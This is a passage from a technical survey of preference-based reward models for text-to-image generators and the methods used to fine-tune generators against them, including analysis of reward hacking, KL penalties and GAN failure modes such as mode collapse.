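- For HPS, Wu and colleagues collected 25,205 choices from a channel on the chat service Discord. Users there typed a prompt, usually received four images, and sent their favourite back to a bot for refinement.
- For ImageReward, a professional annotation company spent two months ranking sets of four to nine images, which yielded 136,892 pairs.
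- For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues built a free web app. Its users saw two images at a time and picked one or declared a tie, and the app then replaced the loser. The training set had 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 people.
- For HPS v2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors, who made 798,090 choices. The images came from nine generators and a collection of real photographs.
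- For HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.17 million choices. Between 9 and 19 people judged each of the newly annotated pairs, and the researchers trained only on those with very high agreement.

Ma and colleagues compared the judges on four test sets. The table gives the percentage of choices each judge predicted correctly, and the same percentage for people where the datasets' creators measured it.

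| Judge | Base network | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | CLIP (image only) | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| HPS | CLIP | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
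| One person | – | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

Random guessing scores 50%, except on the Pick-a-Pic test, where it scored 56.8%. On that test, Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point when either the person or the judge declared a tie.

ImageReward scored 65% on its own test, about as often as two of its annotators agreed with each other. Several judges predict choices better than a person does, which Kirstain and colleagues called "superhuman performance". The people they tested were friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger with an unstated idea in mind had picked. The test also had only 500 choices, so their judge's 2.5-point lead could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues attribute HPS v2's lead over a single person to its training on many annotators, which lets it predict their average taste. Single people scored 85.0% when compared with the average ranking, slightly above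 HPS v2.

More surprisingly, the LAION predictor got 76.8% right on the HPS v2 test without seeing the prompt, which was more than ImageReward got with it and nearly as much as a person. A judge can therefore do well on that test from an image's appearance alone.

Accuracy also depends on how different the two images are. HPS v2 was right 98.8% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. It was right 72.0% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. While a generator is being trained, the judge scores only that generator's images, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy there.

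The judges appear more accurate when they rank whole generators, because random errors on single images average out. HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. Systematic errors do not average out, and those are the errors a generator can learn to exploit.

### Vision-language models as judges

HPSv3 differs from the earlier judges mainly in being built on a vision-language model, a large language model that also accepts images. Using the same training data, Ma and colleagues reached 63.5% on their own test with CLIP as the base, 66.3% with a two-billion-parameter vision-language model and 76.9% with a seven-billion-parameter one.

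The judge is also trained with a different loss, under which it predicts a range for each score instead of a single value, so that comparisons on which people disagree do less harm to training. This change added 2.2 points on the Pick-a-Pic test and less than one point on the other three tests.

Su and colleagues tested whether the judges can tell what is in a picture. They gave each judge one image with a correct caption and a wrong one, so the image's attractiveness could not decide the answer. In one test, Winoground, the two captions describe the same things in different arrangements. CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 scored between 54% and 57% on it, where guessing gives 50%. The judges scored 49% to 52% on a test of object positions and 53% to 58% on one of two counting tests. They were much better at rejecting captions that added an object or attribute, scoring 82% to 96%.

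HPSv3 scored 67% on Winoground and 86% on the positions test, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, scored 83% and 97%. Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens a model's visual understanding. They describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model HPSv3 started from, but Ma and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may reflect progress between the two Qwen models. Better evidence comes from Su and colleagues' own training runs, in which a smaller Qwen model trained on ImageReward's comparisons also lost visual understanding. Gentler training methods prevented only a little of the loss.

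They blame the data, because the picture that people prefer often has both the right number of cats and nicer light, so a judge that learns only about light will still predict most choices. To fix this, they added about 37,000 pairs, each made of one image and two captions, to roughly 120,000 ordinary comparisons. The resulting judge predicted 66.3% of the choices in ImageReward's test, about the same as HPSv3, with much better visual understanding.

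Other developers ask a general vision-language model to compare two images in words. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the model receives the prompt, both images and a list of seven criteria, and returns the winner with a score from 1 to 6. Such a judge may favour an image because it comes first or second, so the researchers present each pair in both orders. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) does the same when testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller models on 365 pairs that differ in spatial layout.

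Smaller specialised models are catching up with general ones. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter judge predicted preferences better than every open judge that outputs only a number, and nearly as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading general models of 2025.

Small differences between these judges' scores mean little, because the tests are short and imperfect. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that one common test has 1,000 pairs and another, GenAI-Bench, has about 1,700. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone can shift a result by three points. *RubricRM* also reports mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench.

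### What the raters judged, and what they did not

According to the published descriptions of the five comparison datasets, nobody comparing the images was asked which picture looked more like a photograph. The Discord and web app users picked the one they liked. HPSv3 annotators considered beauty, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence.

ImageReward's ratings came closest to measuring realism. Its annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt and for "fidelity", meaning that things had their proper form, such as two legs for Spider-Man or one horn for a unicorn. They also ticked boxes for specific problems, and marked malformed bodies in about 21% of images. In the final ranking, fidelity usually outweighed the match to the prompt. But the top fidelity rating was for pictures that were "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors, so the ratings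 mixed correctness with beauty, and a flawless cartoon could earn a 7.

The contractors for HPS v2 had similar guidance. They were told to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to put an attractive, undistorted image above a distorted one even if the distorted one fitted the prompt better. In one example, where the prompt was a cat with two horns, they were to rank a well-drawn cat with elf ears above a blurred cat with structural faults.

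*Rich Human Feedback* is an exception, since its raters scored plausibility separately from the match to the prompt.

Kirstain and colleagues left realism out because, they argued, people mainly use image generators to make "fiction", which no camera could capture. They had people rank images from nine set-ups, which were three generators at three strengths of guidance, a setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. They then ranked the same set-ups by FID, which measures how closely a set of images resembles real ones. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with a correlation of –0.90. Their explanation was that stronger guidance makes images more vivid, which people usually like, but also less like the reference photographs. Nine set-ups are a small sample, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. In the Discord data, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in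 FID between the images that users chose and those they passed over.

If people choose vivid images over typical ones, a judge that predicts their choices well will score vivid images higher. PickScore seems to lean this way. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often picked a more attractive image than CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely.

Including real photographs in the comparisons helps the judge learn some of what generated images lack. HPS v2's data had about 28,000, which Ma and colleagues considered too low in quality to set an upper standard. For HPSv3 they added 57,759 better ones, the top 10% in each category as scored by an aesthetic predictor, so an earlier judge partly determined which photographs the new one was trained on.

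The ratings don't measure variety or novelty, because raters saw a few images for one prompt at a time and nobody asked them to check for copies of training pictures.

### Low scores for detailed images

The CLIP and BLIP judges may also underrate the best images. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a paper from the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV, trace this to the way CLIP measures a match. Their approximate formula divides the information that image and text share by the square root of the product of their totals:

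$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Here $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v)$ the information in the image and $I(v;t)$ the part they share. Suppose the text contains 10 units. A plain image with 10 units, 8 of them shared, scores $8/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.80. A richer image with 20 units, 9 of them shared, fits the text better but scores $9/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.64. The added texture and atmosphere lower its score because they aren't in the prompt. Ba and colleagues argue that such judges could therefore help an older generator, which still gets prompts wrong, but push a strong one towards sparse images.

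To test the judges, they took pairs of images from the Pick-a-Pic data, in which a user had preferred one image and rejected the other. They had a language model write a more detailed version of each prompt and a leading generator produce a third image from it. They assumed that a good judge should score the third image highest. CLIP scored it above the user's preferred image only 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPS v2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, did best of the existing judges at 77.8%.

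These figures fit the explanation for CLIP and ImageReward, but PickScore and HPS v2 usually favoured the detailed image. Ba and colleagues also assumed the correct ranking. They put the third image first because of how they had made it, but some users may have preferred the simpler picture that matched what they typed.

They also trained new judges on these triplets, which then picked the third image every time. This may only reflect a recognisable style in the third images, which came from different generators. On the pairs that users themselves had decided, the best new judge was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

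## Optimising a generator against a fixed judge

Once developers have a judge, they can freeze it and tune a generator to raise its scores. They usually start from a diffusion model that already makes good pictures. If $x_0$ is a finished image, $c$ its prompt and $r(x_0,c)$ the judge's score, the aim is to adjust the generator's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average score

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]$$

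over many prompts and random inputs.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and runs the same network perhaps 50 times, each time turning a noisy image $x_t$ into a slightly cleaner one, $x_{t-1}$. The judge scores only the finished image, which makes it hard to tell how each step should change. Policy-gradient methods work this out from the score alone, while direct-gradient methods also use the gradient of the score with respect to the image.

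### Policy gradients

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats denoising as a sequence of actions. Each action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the last action receives a reward, which is the judge's score.

Splitting the process into moves avoids a technical obstacle. Nobody can practically calculate the probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular finished image, because too many noisy routes lead to it. A single step is much simpler. The network outputs a centre $\mu$, and the sampling procedure adds random Gaussian noise of a known size $\sigma_t$, so the probability of each step has an exact formula. The gradient of the average score is then

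$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the centre is $(x_{t-1}-\mu)/\sigma_t^2$, which points from the centre to the random draw. The update therefore moves the centre towards draws that led to high scores. HumanGAN's estimate from paid listeners also weights random changes by the response they got. In DDPO, the random changes are the noise that sampling already adds.

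The judge can be anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues trained generators on the LAION aesthetic predictor and also on the size of the image file after compression. For another reward, a vision-language model described each picture, and a text-comparison program measured how well the description matched the prompt.

Making new images for every update takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a batch for several updates. They weight each generation step by the ratio of its probability under the current parameters to its probability under the parameters that produced it. This ratio becomes unreliable if the two sets of parameters differ too much. Developers therefore clip it, so that pushing it outside a narrow range doesn't improve the objective.

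### Scoring images against their group

Raw scores are a blunt signal. If every image scores between 21 and 23, the formula reinforces all of them almost equally. Two methods from May 2025 deal with this by comparing images made for the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, both adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the training of language models. The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and each image's score is converted into an advantage:

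$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four images score 21.7, 21.9, 21.9 and 22.5. Their mean is 22.0, and they differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5. The average squared difference is 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing each difference by 0.3 gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the steps that produced the last image more likely and the steps that produced the other three less likely.

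Scores of 19, 21, 21 and 27 would give the same advantages. The division keeps the updates at a similar strength for every prompt, whatever the judge's scale, but it also makes small differences count as much as large ones. When the images in a group are about equally good, the differences between their scores may be mostly the judge's random error, which the division magnifies.

Every denoising step of an image gets the same advantage, although some steps may have mattered far more than others. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) introduces a later variant that assigns credit step by step.

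Many recent generators are flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that add no noise along the way. The same starting noise always leads to the same image, so there are no random draws to reinforce. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO restore the randomness by changing the equation that the sampling procedure follows, from $dx_t=v_t\,dt$, where $v_t$ is the network's output, to

$$dx_t=\Big(v_t-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

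The last term adds noise. Generation runs backwards in time, from noise to picture, so the term with $\nabla\log p_t$ pulls each image towards more probable ones. This cancels the spreading effect of the noise, so in theory the distribution of images at each stage is unchanged. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion.

In tests of Flow-GRPO, too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the pictures, so they received no reward. Training can also use rougher pictures than the finished generator produces. Cutting the steps used to generate each training picture from 40 to 10 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

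Flow-GRPO also shows the advantage of needing only a score. For counting objects, the reward was $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects a detector found and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. An image with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. Training with rewards like this raised the generator's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%.

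### Direct gradients

Direct methods use the slopes that a neural-network judge provides along with its score. As in GAN training, the chain rule carries them back to the generator's parameters, but here they pass through one or more denoising steps on the way:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

Xu and colleagues introduced one such method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), along with their ImageReward judge. ReFL stops the denoising at a random point near the end and has the network predict the clean image in a single step. The judge scores that prediction, and the gradients pass back through only that step.

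Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It generates a complete image, then passes the reward's gradient back through all 50 sampling steps. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added parameters, known as LoRA weights, and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them.

Going back through every step worked less well than stopping early, because the gradients grew very large as they passed through more steps and made training difficult. Using only the last step was the most efficient use of computing. Training on that step still changes the whole process, because the same network performs every step. A further version, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to the finished picture, removes it again, and averages the gradients over several repeats. With two repeats, it learned about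 twice as fast as the plain last-step version and used roughly 10% more computing.

Clark and colleagues reported that their approach raised scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after the predictor had scored 50,000 images, so a 200-fold reduction would mean about 250 images. The DDPO figure came from a new run by its developers, because their original experiment had a bug. Using direct gradients takes more computation per image, so the saving in computing time is probably smaller than the saving in images.

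### What speaks for each method

Direct gradients are much faster because they use the judge's slopes, but policy gradients can use judges that have no usable slopes, such as an object counter, a person, or a vision-language model that answers in words. Xue and colleagues trained a generator on a score reduced to pass or fail. The slope of that score is zero everywhere except at the pass mark, so a direct method would learn nothing from it.

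Direct methods also need more memory when the judge is larger, because they must hold its internal calculations along with the generator's. Xue and colleagues describe this as a serious burden for video.

Direct gradients don't necessarily reach a higher final score. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2.1, an update of the HPS v2 judge. The average score rose from 0.239 to 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with their own method, DanceGRPO. They ran the other methods themselves, and the lead over ReFL is small.

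They also reported that DDPO becomes unstable with more than about 100 prompts, although Black and colleagues had used it with up to 398. When Xue and colleagues applied DDPO's objective to flow-matching models, training always broke down. In their view, this instability was why developers of commercial generators still relied mainly on ReFL and on methods that learn from pairs of images without a separate judge.

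Direct gradients may also make a judge easier to exploit. A policy gradient can only reinforce images that the generator happens to produce, so an image that the judge overrates must turn up by chance before training can favour it. Direct gradients can steer the generator towards such an image before any sample has come close to it. Clark and colleagues deliberately used gradients to tune a generator so that an image classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The classifier's score for "cat" rose because the animals acquired cat-like textures, though they largely kept their original shapes.

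That experiment shows that direct gradients can exploit a network's weaknesses, but it had no policy-gradient run for comparison. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of method as vulnerable. A fair test would compare the two at equal scores, because after the same number of updates the faster method will have raised the score further and had more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

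### Why the best average score means a single image

Both methods raise the average score, and the highest possible average leaves no room for variety. Let $M$ be the highest score that any image can get for a given prompt, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$. The average score is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)=M-\sum_x p(x)\,\big(M-r(x)\big)$$

No term in the sum on the right can be negative, so the average reaches $M$ only if every term is zero, which requires $p(x)=0$ for every image that scores less than $M$. If only one image has the top score, the best generator returns that image every time, whatever random noise it starts from. If several images tie, any mixture of them is equally good, and so is returning just one of them every time.

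A generator that alternates between a picture scoring 4.9 and a picture scoring 5.0 averages 4.95. It can raise that average to 5.0 by producing only the second picture, and the objective does not penalise the loss of variety. This argument extends Barnett's result about frozen discriminators to any fixed judge.

Jena and colleagues proved the result in a general form and concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when developers maximise the expected score without any restraint. This holds for any training method, because the proof concerns only the objective. They also showed that switching off random parts of the judge during training doesn't help, because the average score over all the resulting judges is another fixed score with its own best image. The same argument applies to a weighted sum of several judges.

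Their conclusion contradicts Clark and colleagues, who wrote that "reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards". The disagreement is partly about what counts as reward hacking. Jena and colleagues mean the loss of variety, which would happen even with a judge that scored every picture correctly. Clark and colleagues have a point, though, because the quality of the picture that remains depends on the judge. The generator would end up repeating one excellent photograph if the judge were perfect, but with a flawed judge it could settle on a picture that no person would choose.

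The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of images. A real network may be unable to turn every random input into exactly the same picture, and developers normally stop training long before the optimum. But the objective pushes the generator towards less variety throughout training, and Jena and colleagues saw a severe loss of variety even when they trained only LoRA weights.

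### The optimum under a KL penalty

The usual restraint is a cost on moving away from the reference model, the generator as it was before reward training. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(p(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ over the images that the new generator makes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the generator produces more images that the reference model rarely made. With a penalty of weight $b$, the objective for one prompt becomes

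$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(x)\big]-b\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[r(x)-b\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the best distribution in a few lines. Since $r(x)=b\log e^{r(x)/b}$, the score can move inside the logarithm:

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}}\right]$$

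The bottom of this fraction isn't yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$, gives one:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

The objective then equals $b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term depends only on the reference model, the judge and $b$, so the generator cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $p=p^*$.

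The best generator can therefore make every image that the reference model can, but it multiplies each image's probability by $e^{r(x)/b}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When $b$ is very large, the multipliers are all close to 1, so the probabilities barely change. As $b$ approaches zero, the generator again makes almost nothing but the image with the top score.

### How a rare glitch takes over

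Suppose 89.9% of the reference model's pictures are ordinary photographs, which the judge scores 1. Another 10% have over-saturated colours, which the judge scores slightly higher, at 2. The remaining 0.1% are glitches that mean nothing to a person, but the judge wrongly scores them 8.

At $b=1$, the photographs get a weight of $0.899\times e^{1}$, or 2.44. The over-saturated pictures get $0.1\times e^{2}$, or 0.74, and the glitch gets $0.001\times e^{8}$, or 2.98. The weights add up to 6.16, so the glitch's share is 2.98/6.16, or 48%. The table shows the same calculation for three values of $b$.

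| | Reference model | $b=2$ | $b=1$ | $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (score 1) | 89.9% | 82.0% | 39.6% | 0.07% |
| Over-saturated pictures (score 2) | 10.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 0.06% |
| Glitch (score 8) | 0.1% | 3.0% | 48.4% | 99.9% |
| Average score | 1.11 | 1.36 | 4.51 | 7.99 |

At $b=2$, most of the generator's pictures are still ordinary photographs, and the most visible change is a moderate rise in over-saturated ones. At $b=0.5$, it makes almost nothing but the glitch. The change is abrupt because the weights are exponential. The penalised optimum multiplies the glitch's odds relative to an ordinary photograph by $e^{7/b}$, which is about 33 at $b=2$, 1,100 at $b=1$ and 1.2 million at $b=0.5$.

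The average score rises throughout training, and it rises fastest when the pictures are deteriorating most. A developer who watched only this score would think training was going very well.

A single rare error in the judge can therefore dominate the generator's output as the pressure to score well increases. Even if the reference model produced the glitch only once in a million pictures, the glitch's share at $b=0.5$ would still be about 42%. The size of the error matters much more than its rarity, because the score is in the exponent. If the judge never overrated the glitch, the generator would be flawed but would not collapse, with over-saturated pictures making up about 45% of its output at $b=0.5$.

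Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the problem. A test of 500 pairs drawn from this reference model contains 1,000 pictures, with a 37% chance that none is the glitch. If one did appear, it would change the judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Training against two judges with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures could therefore produce very different results.

### From the formula to a real training run

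The formula describes an ideal end point. A simple way to train towards it is to generate pictures with the reference model, weight each by $e^{r/b}$, and retrain the generator on the weighted pictures. Black and colleagues tested this method, called reward-weighted regression, and found it less effective than DDPO. They point out that the method only roughly follows the theory in diffusion models, because the usual denoising loss isn't an exact likelihood.

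In the ideal case, repeating the procedure also weakens the restraint. If each round starts from the previous round's generator, the weights multiply to $e^{nr/b}$ after $n$ rounds. Four rounds at the apparently safe $b=2$ therefore give the same 99.9% glitch result as one round at $b=0.5$. The same happens if developers keep the penalty but reset the reference model to the latest generator after each round.

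A policy gradient can reinforce the glitch only after the generator has made it, but this is a weak safeguard at the scale of real training. DanceGRPO's standard settings use 12 images for each of 32 prompts, or 384 images per round. A glitch that appears in one image in a thousand would turn up in about a third of the rounds. Xue and colleagues also tried making up to 256 images per prompt and training only on the eight best and eight worst, which sped up learning. At the same glitch rate, a pool of 256 has a 23% chance of containing the glitch, compared with 1.6% for a pool of 16, and the glitch's high score would put it among the eight best.

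The group-normalised advantage limits how strongly one glitch can affect a single update. If 11 of 12 images have equal scores and the other scores higher, its advantage is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, whether it leads by 7 points or 700. But dividing by the group's standard deviation also weakens the penalty when scores are close together, because it changes the balance between score and penalty in the same way as multiplying $b$ by that standard deviation. In the four-image example, where the standard deviation was 0.3, a $b$ of 1 acts like a $b$ of 0.3 on the original scores.

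The penalty may also restrain the generator less than the formula implies. Liu, Li and colleagues explain that training estimates the penalty from pictures that the current generator makes. Once the generator stops making some kind of picture, the samples include none of that kind, so the estimate misses that it has become too rare. The penalty then pulls the generator back towards the reference model less strongly where variety has already been lost, and training can settle on a narrower range of pictures than $p^*$ covers.

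Developers also have to approximate the penalty, because they cannot calculate the KL divergence between finished images. Instead, they add up the divergences of the individual denoising steps. In Flow-GRPO, each step's divergence depends on the squared distance between the tuned model's prediction and the reference model's.

The penalty weight $b$ has no standard value. When Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion against PickScore, the larger one, SDXL, produced good pictures at a weight of 10, but the smaller one, version 1.4, failed at similar values and did best at 0.1. Each value they tried required a separate training run, which used 32 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

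A stronger penalty also reduces the reward, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, so practice varies. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out of DanceGRPO because it made little difference in their tests, while Flow-GRPO and *AdaGRPO* (2026) include it. Without the penalty, $b$ is zero and the only optimum is the top-scoring image, so how varied the generator's images are depends on how slowly training moves and when the developers stop it.

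## Strange images from a discriminator that keeps learning

A GAN's discriminator changes throughout training, so its errors rarely last. If the generator starts making many pictures with the same fault, the next few updates usually lower their scores. GANs have still produced many strange images, and the discriminator was not always the cause. The score it gives a faulty picture helps identify the cause. The discriminator failed to detect the fault if it scores the picture as high as a sound one. If the score is low and the generator keeps making such pictures, the cause lies in the generator's design or in the way training adjusts the two networks.

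### Mode collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator would turn too many of its random inputs into the same image. This is mode collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that complete collapse is rare and partial collapse common. In a partial collapse, many images share a colour or texture, or show the same dog from different angles.

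Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed the process using points on a plane instead of photographs. The points formed eight tight clusters evenly spaced around a circle. A generator that had learned the data would put an eighth of its points in each cluster. The ordinary GAN put nearly all of them in one cluster, then moved them to another, and kept moving them around the circle without ever spreading them out. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports the same behaviour with six clusters.

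The formula for the ideal discriminator explains the movement. Each cluster holds 12.5% of the real points. If the generator puts all its points into one cluster, points there score 0.125/(0.125 + 1), or about 0.11, while points in the seven clusters it left empty score 1. The generator would therefore score much higher by moving to another cluster. Its points all sit in the same place, where the discriminator's slope is nearly the same for each of them, so they tend to move together. Once they reach a new cluster together, the discriminator lowers the score there. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which two players who keep adjusting to each other's last move may never settle down.

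The discriminator does reject the repeated points, but each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, and the best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce a single image. Metz and colleagues describe every ordinary update as a partial collapse. To test this, they calculated how the discriminator would change over its next ten updates and included that response in the generator's gradient, a technique called unrolling. With the same small networks, the generator's points then spread over all eight clusters, so the original failure was one of optimisation.

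The tutorial gives different evidence for a similar conclusion, that the choice of loss is probably not the main cause of collapse. GANs built on other measures of distance also collapse, and they often produce fewer kinds of image than the Jensen-Shannon divergence would favour.

A weak discriminator makes the generator's output less varied. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on stacks of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, an ordinary GAN produced about 31 combinations on average, and unrolling raised this to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, unrolling raised the average from 628 to 817. Larger networks produced all 1,000 without unrolling.

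On real images, a developer who looks only at samples can miss mode collapse during training. Metz and colleagues trained ordinary and unrolled GANs on small photographs of ten kinds of object and saw no obvious difference between their samples. They then searched each generator's possible outputs for the closest match to particular training images. Among four versions, the ordinary GAN gave the best match for 0.63% of the images, while the version with ten unrolled steps gave the best match for 61%. Dropping the rarer kinds of image can even improve the samples, because the generator then concentrates on the most typical ones.

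*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reports collapse in BigGAN, a much larger model that makes images of a requested class. Some versions produced only one or two different images for a few classes while the other classes stayed varied, so an average over all classes could have hidden the problem. The internal numbers representing the collapsed classes had grown unusually large, which gave the researchers a sign to look for.

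Their models also suffered a more general breakdown, in which image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred training steps. Beforehand, some of the generator's layers amplified their inputs increasingly strongly, but the breakdown did not occur at any particular level of amplification. Brock and colleagues went back to copies of a model saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before the breakdown and changed the training from there. The discriminator remained stable when they froze the generator, but freezing the discriminator made the generator collapse at once, and the discriminator's loss rose from its usual range of 0 to 3 to more than 300. Slowing the discriminator's learning also caused immediate collapse. The discriminator has to keep up with the generator, as the 2014 warning implied, but giving it extra updates did not prevent the breakdown. The extra updates either made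 no difference or delayed the breakdown while producing poor results.

### Wrong counts and impossible bodies

One early remedy for mode collapse let the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch, so that repetition lowered the score. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, this worked well enough that other faults became the most obvious. GANs trained on ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels drew animals with the wrong number of body parts, though the fur and colouring were often convincing. Many objects looked flat or faced the viewer squarely. One animal, which the tutorial calls "Fallout Cow", stood on two legs and on four at the same time.

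The discriminators of the time were convolutional networks, which work upwards from small patches. Such a network can check fur patch by patch, but to count legs it has to combine information from distant parts of the picture. These discriminators therefore plausibly checked texture much better than structure. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN was better at dogs, which differ mostly in texture, than at crowds, which have more large-scale structure. But ImageNet also has many dogs and few crowds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

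The generator may also be at fault. *Evaluating the distribution learning capabilities of GANs* (2019) describes tests on artificial scenes in which the number of similar objects was fixed and only their positions varied. GANs failed to keep the number right, even without the clutter of natural photographs. In the paper's non-image experiments, GANs tended to have difficulty with data whose distribution had gaps. Gaps could cause trouble with images too. Because a generator is continuous, if one random input gives a horse facing left and another gives a horse facing right, the inputs in between must give intermediate images, which may show a horse with five legs. A perfect discriminator would score such images badly, but training could only make them rarer.

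In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) suggest that as the discriminator penalises broken images, the generator stretches the range of inputs that give good images and squeezes the broken ones into narrow regions, where a small change in the input alters the picture a lot. They measured this sensitivity for individual cat images. Images from less sensitive regions usually showed well-formed cats, while those from more sensitive regions were often malformed.

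This measurement also revealed faults that the usual scores missed. The researchers compared two cat generators with the same FID, 8.53, and nearly the same results on two other standard measures. The one that more often produced recognisably cat-shaped animals had an average sensitivity of 387, compared with 924 for the other. The classifiers behind FID tend to use texture more than shape, so a developer who relied on FID alone could miss the same errors as the discriminator.

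It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from the discriminator. Settling this would require comparing its scores for malformed animals with its scores for well-formed ones. The tutorial leans towards network design as the cause, saying that better architectures could presumably fix many of these faults.

### Droplets in StyleGAN images

StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018, made some of the most convincing artificial faces of its time, but most of its images contained a small blob that looked like a drop of water. Karras and colleagues found the blob in the generator's intermediate calculations even when it was invisible in the finished picture. It first appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and grew stronger at each later stage. They called the blob puzzling, because a discriminator should easily learn to reject something so consistent.

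The proposed explanation involves a step called instance normalisation. Inside the generator, an image is represented as a stack of grids of numbers called feature maps. Instance normalisation rescales each map separately to a standard average and spread, which removes information about the maps' relative strengths. The generator can get around this by placing one huge value in a map.

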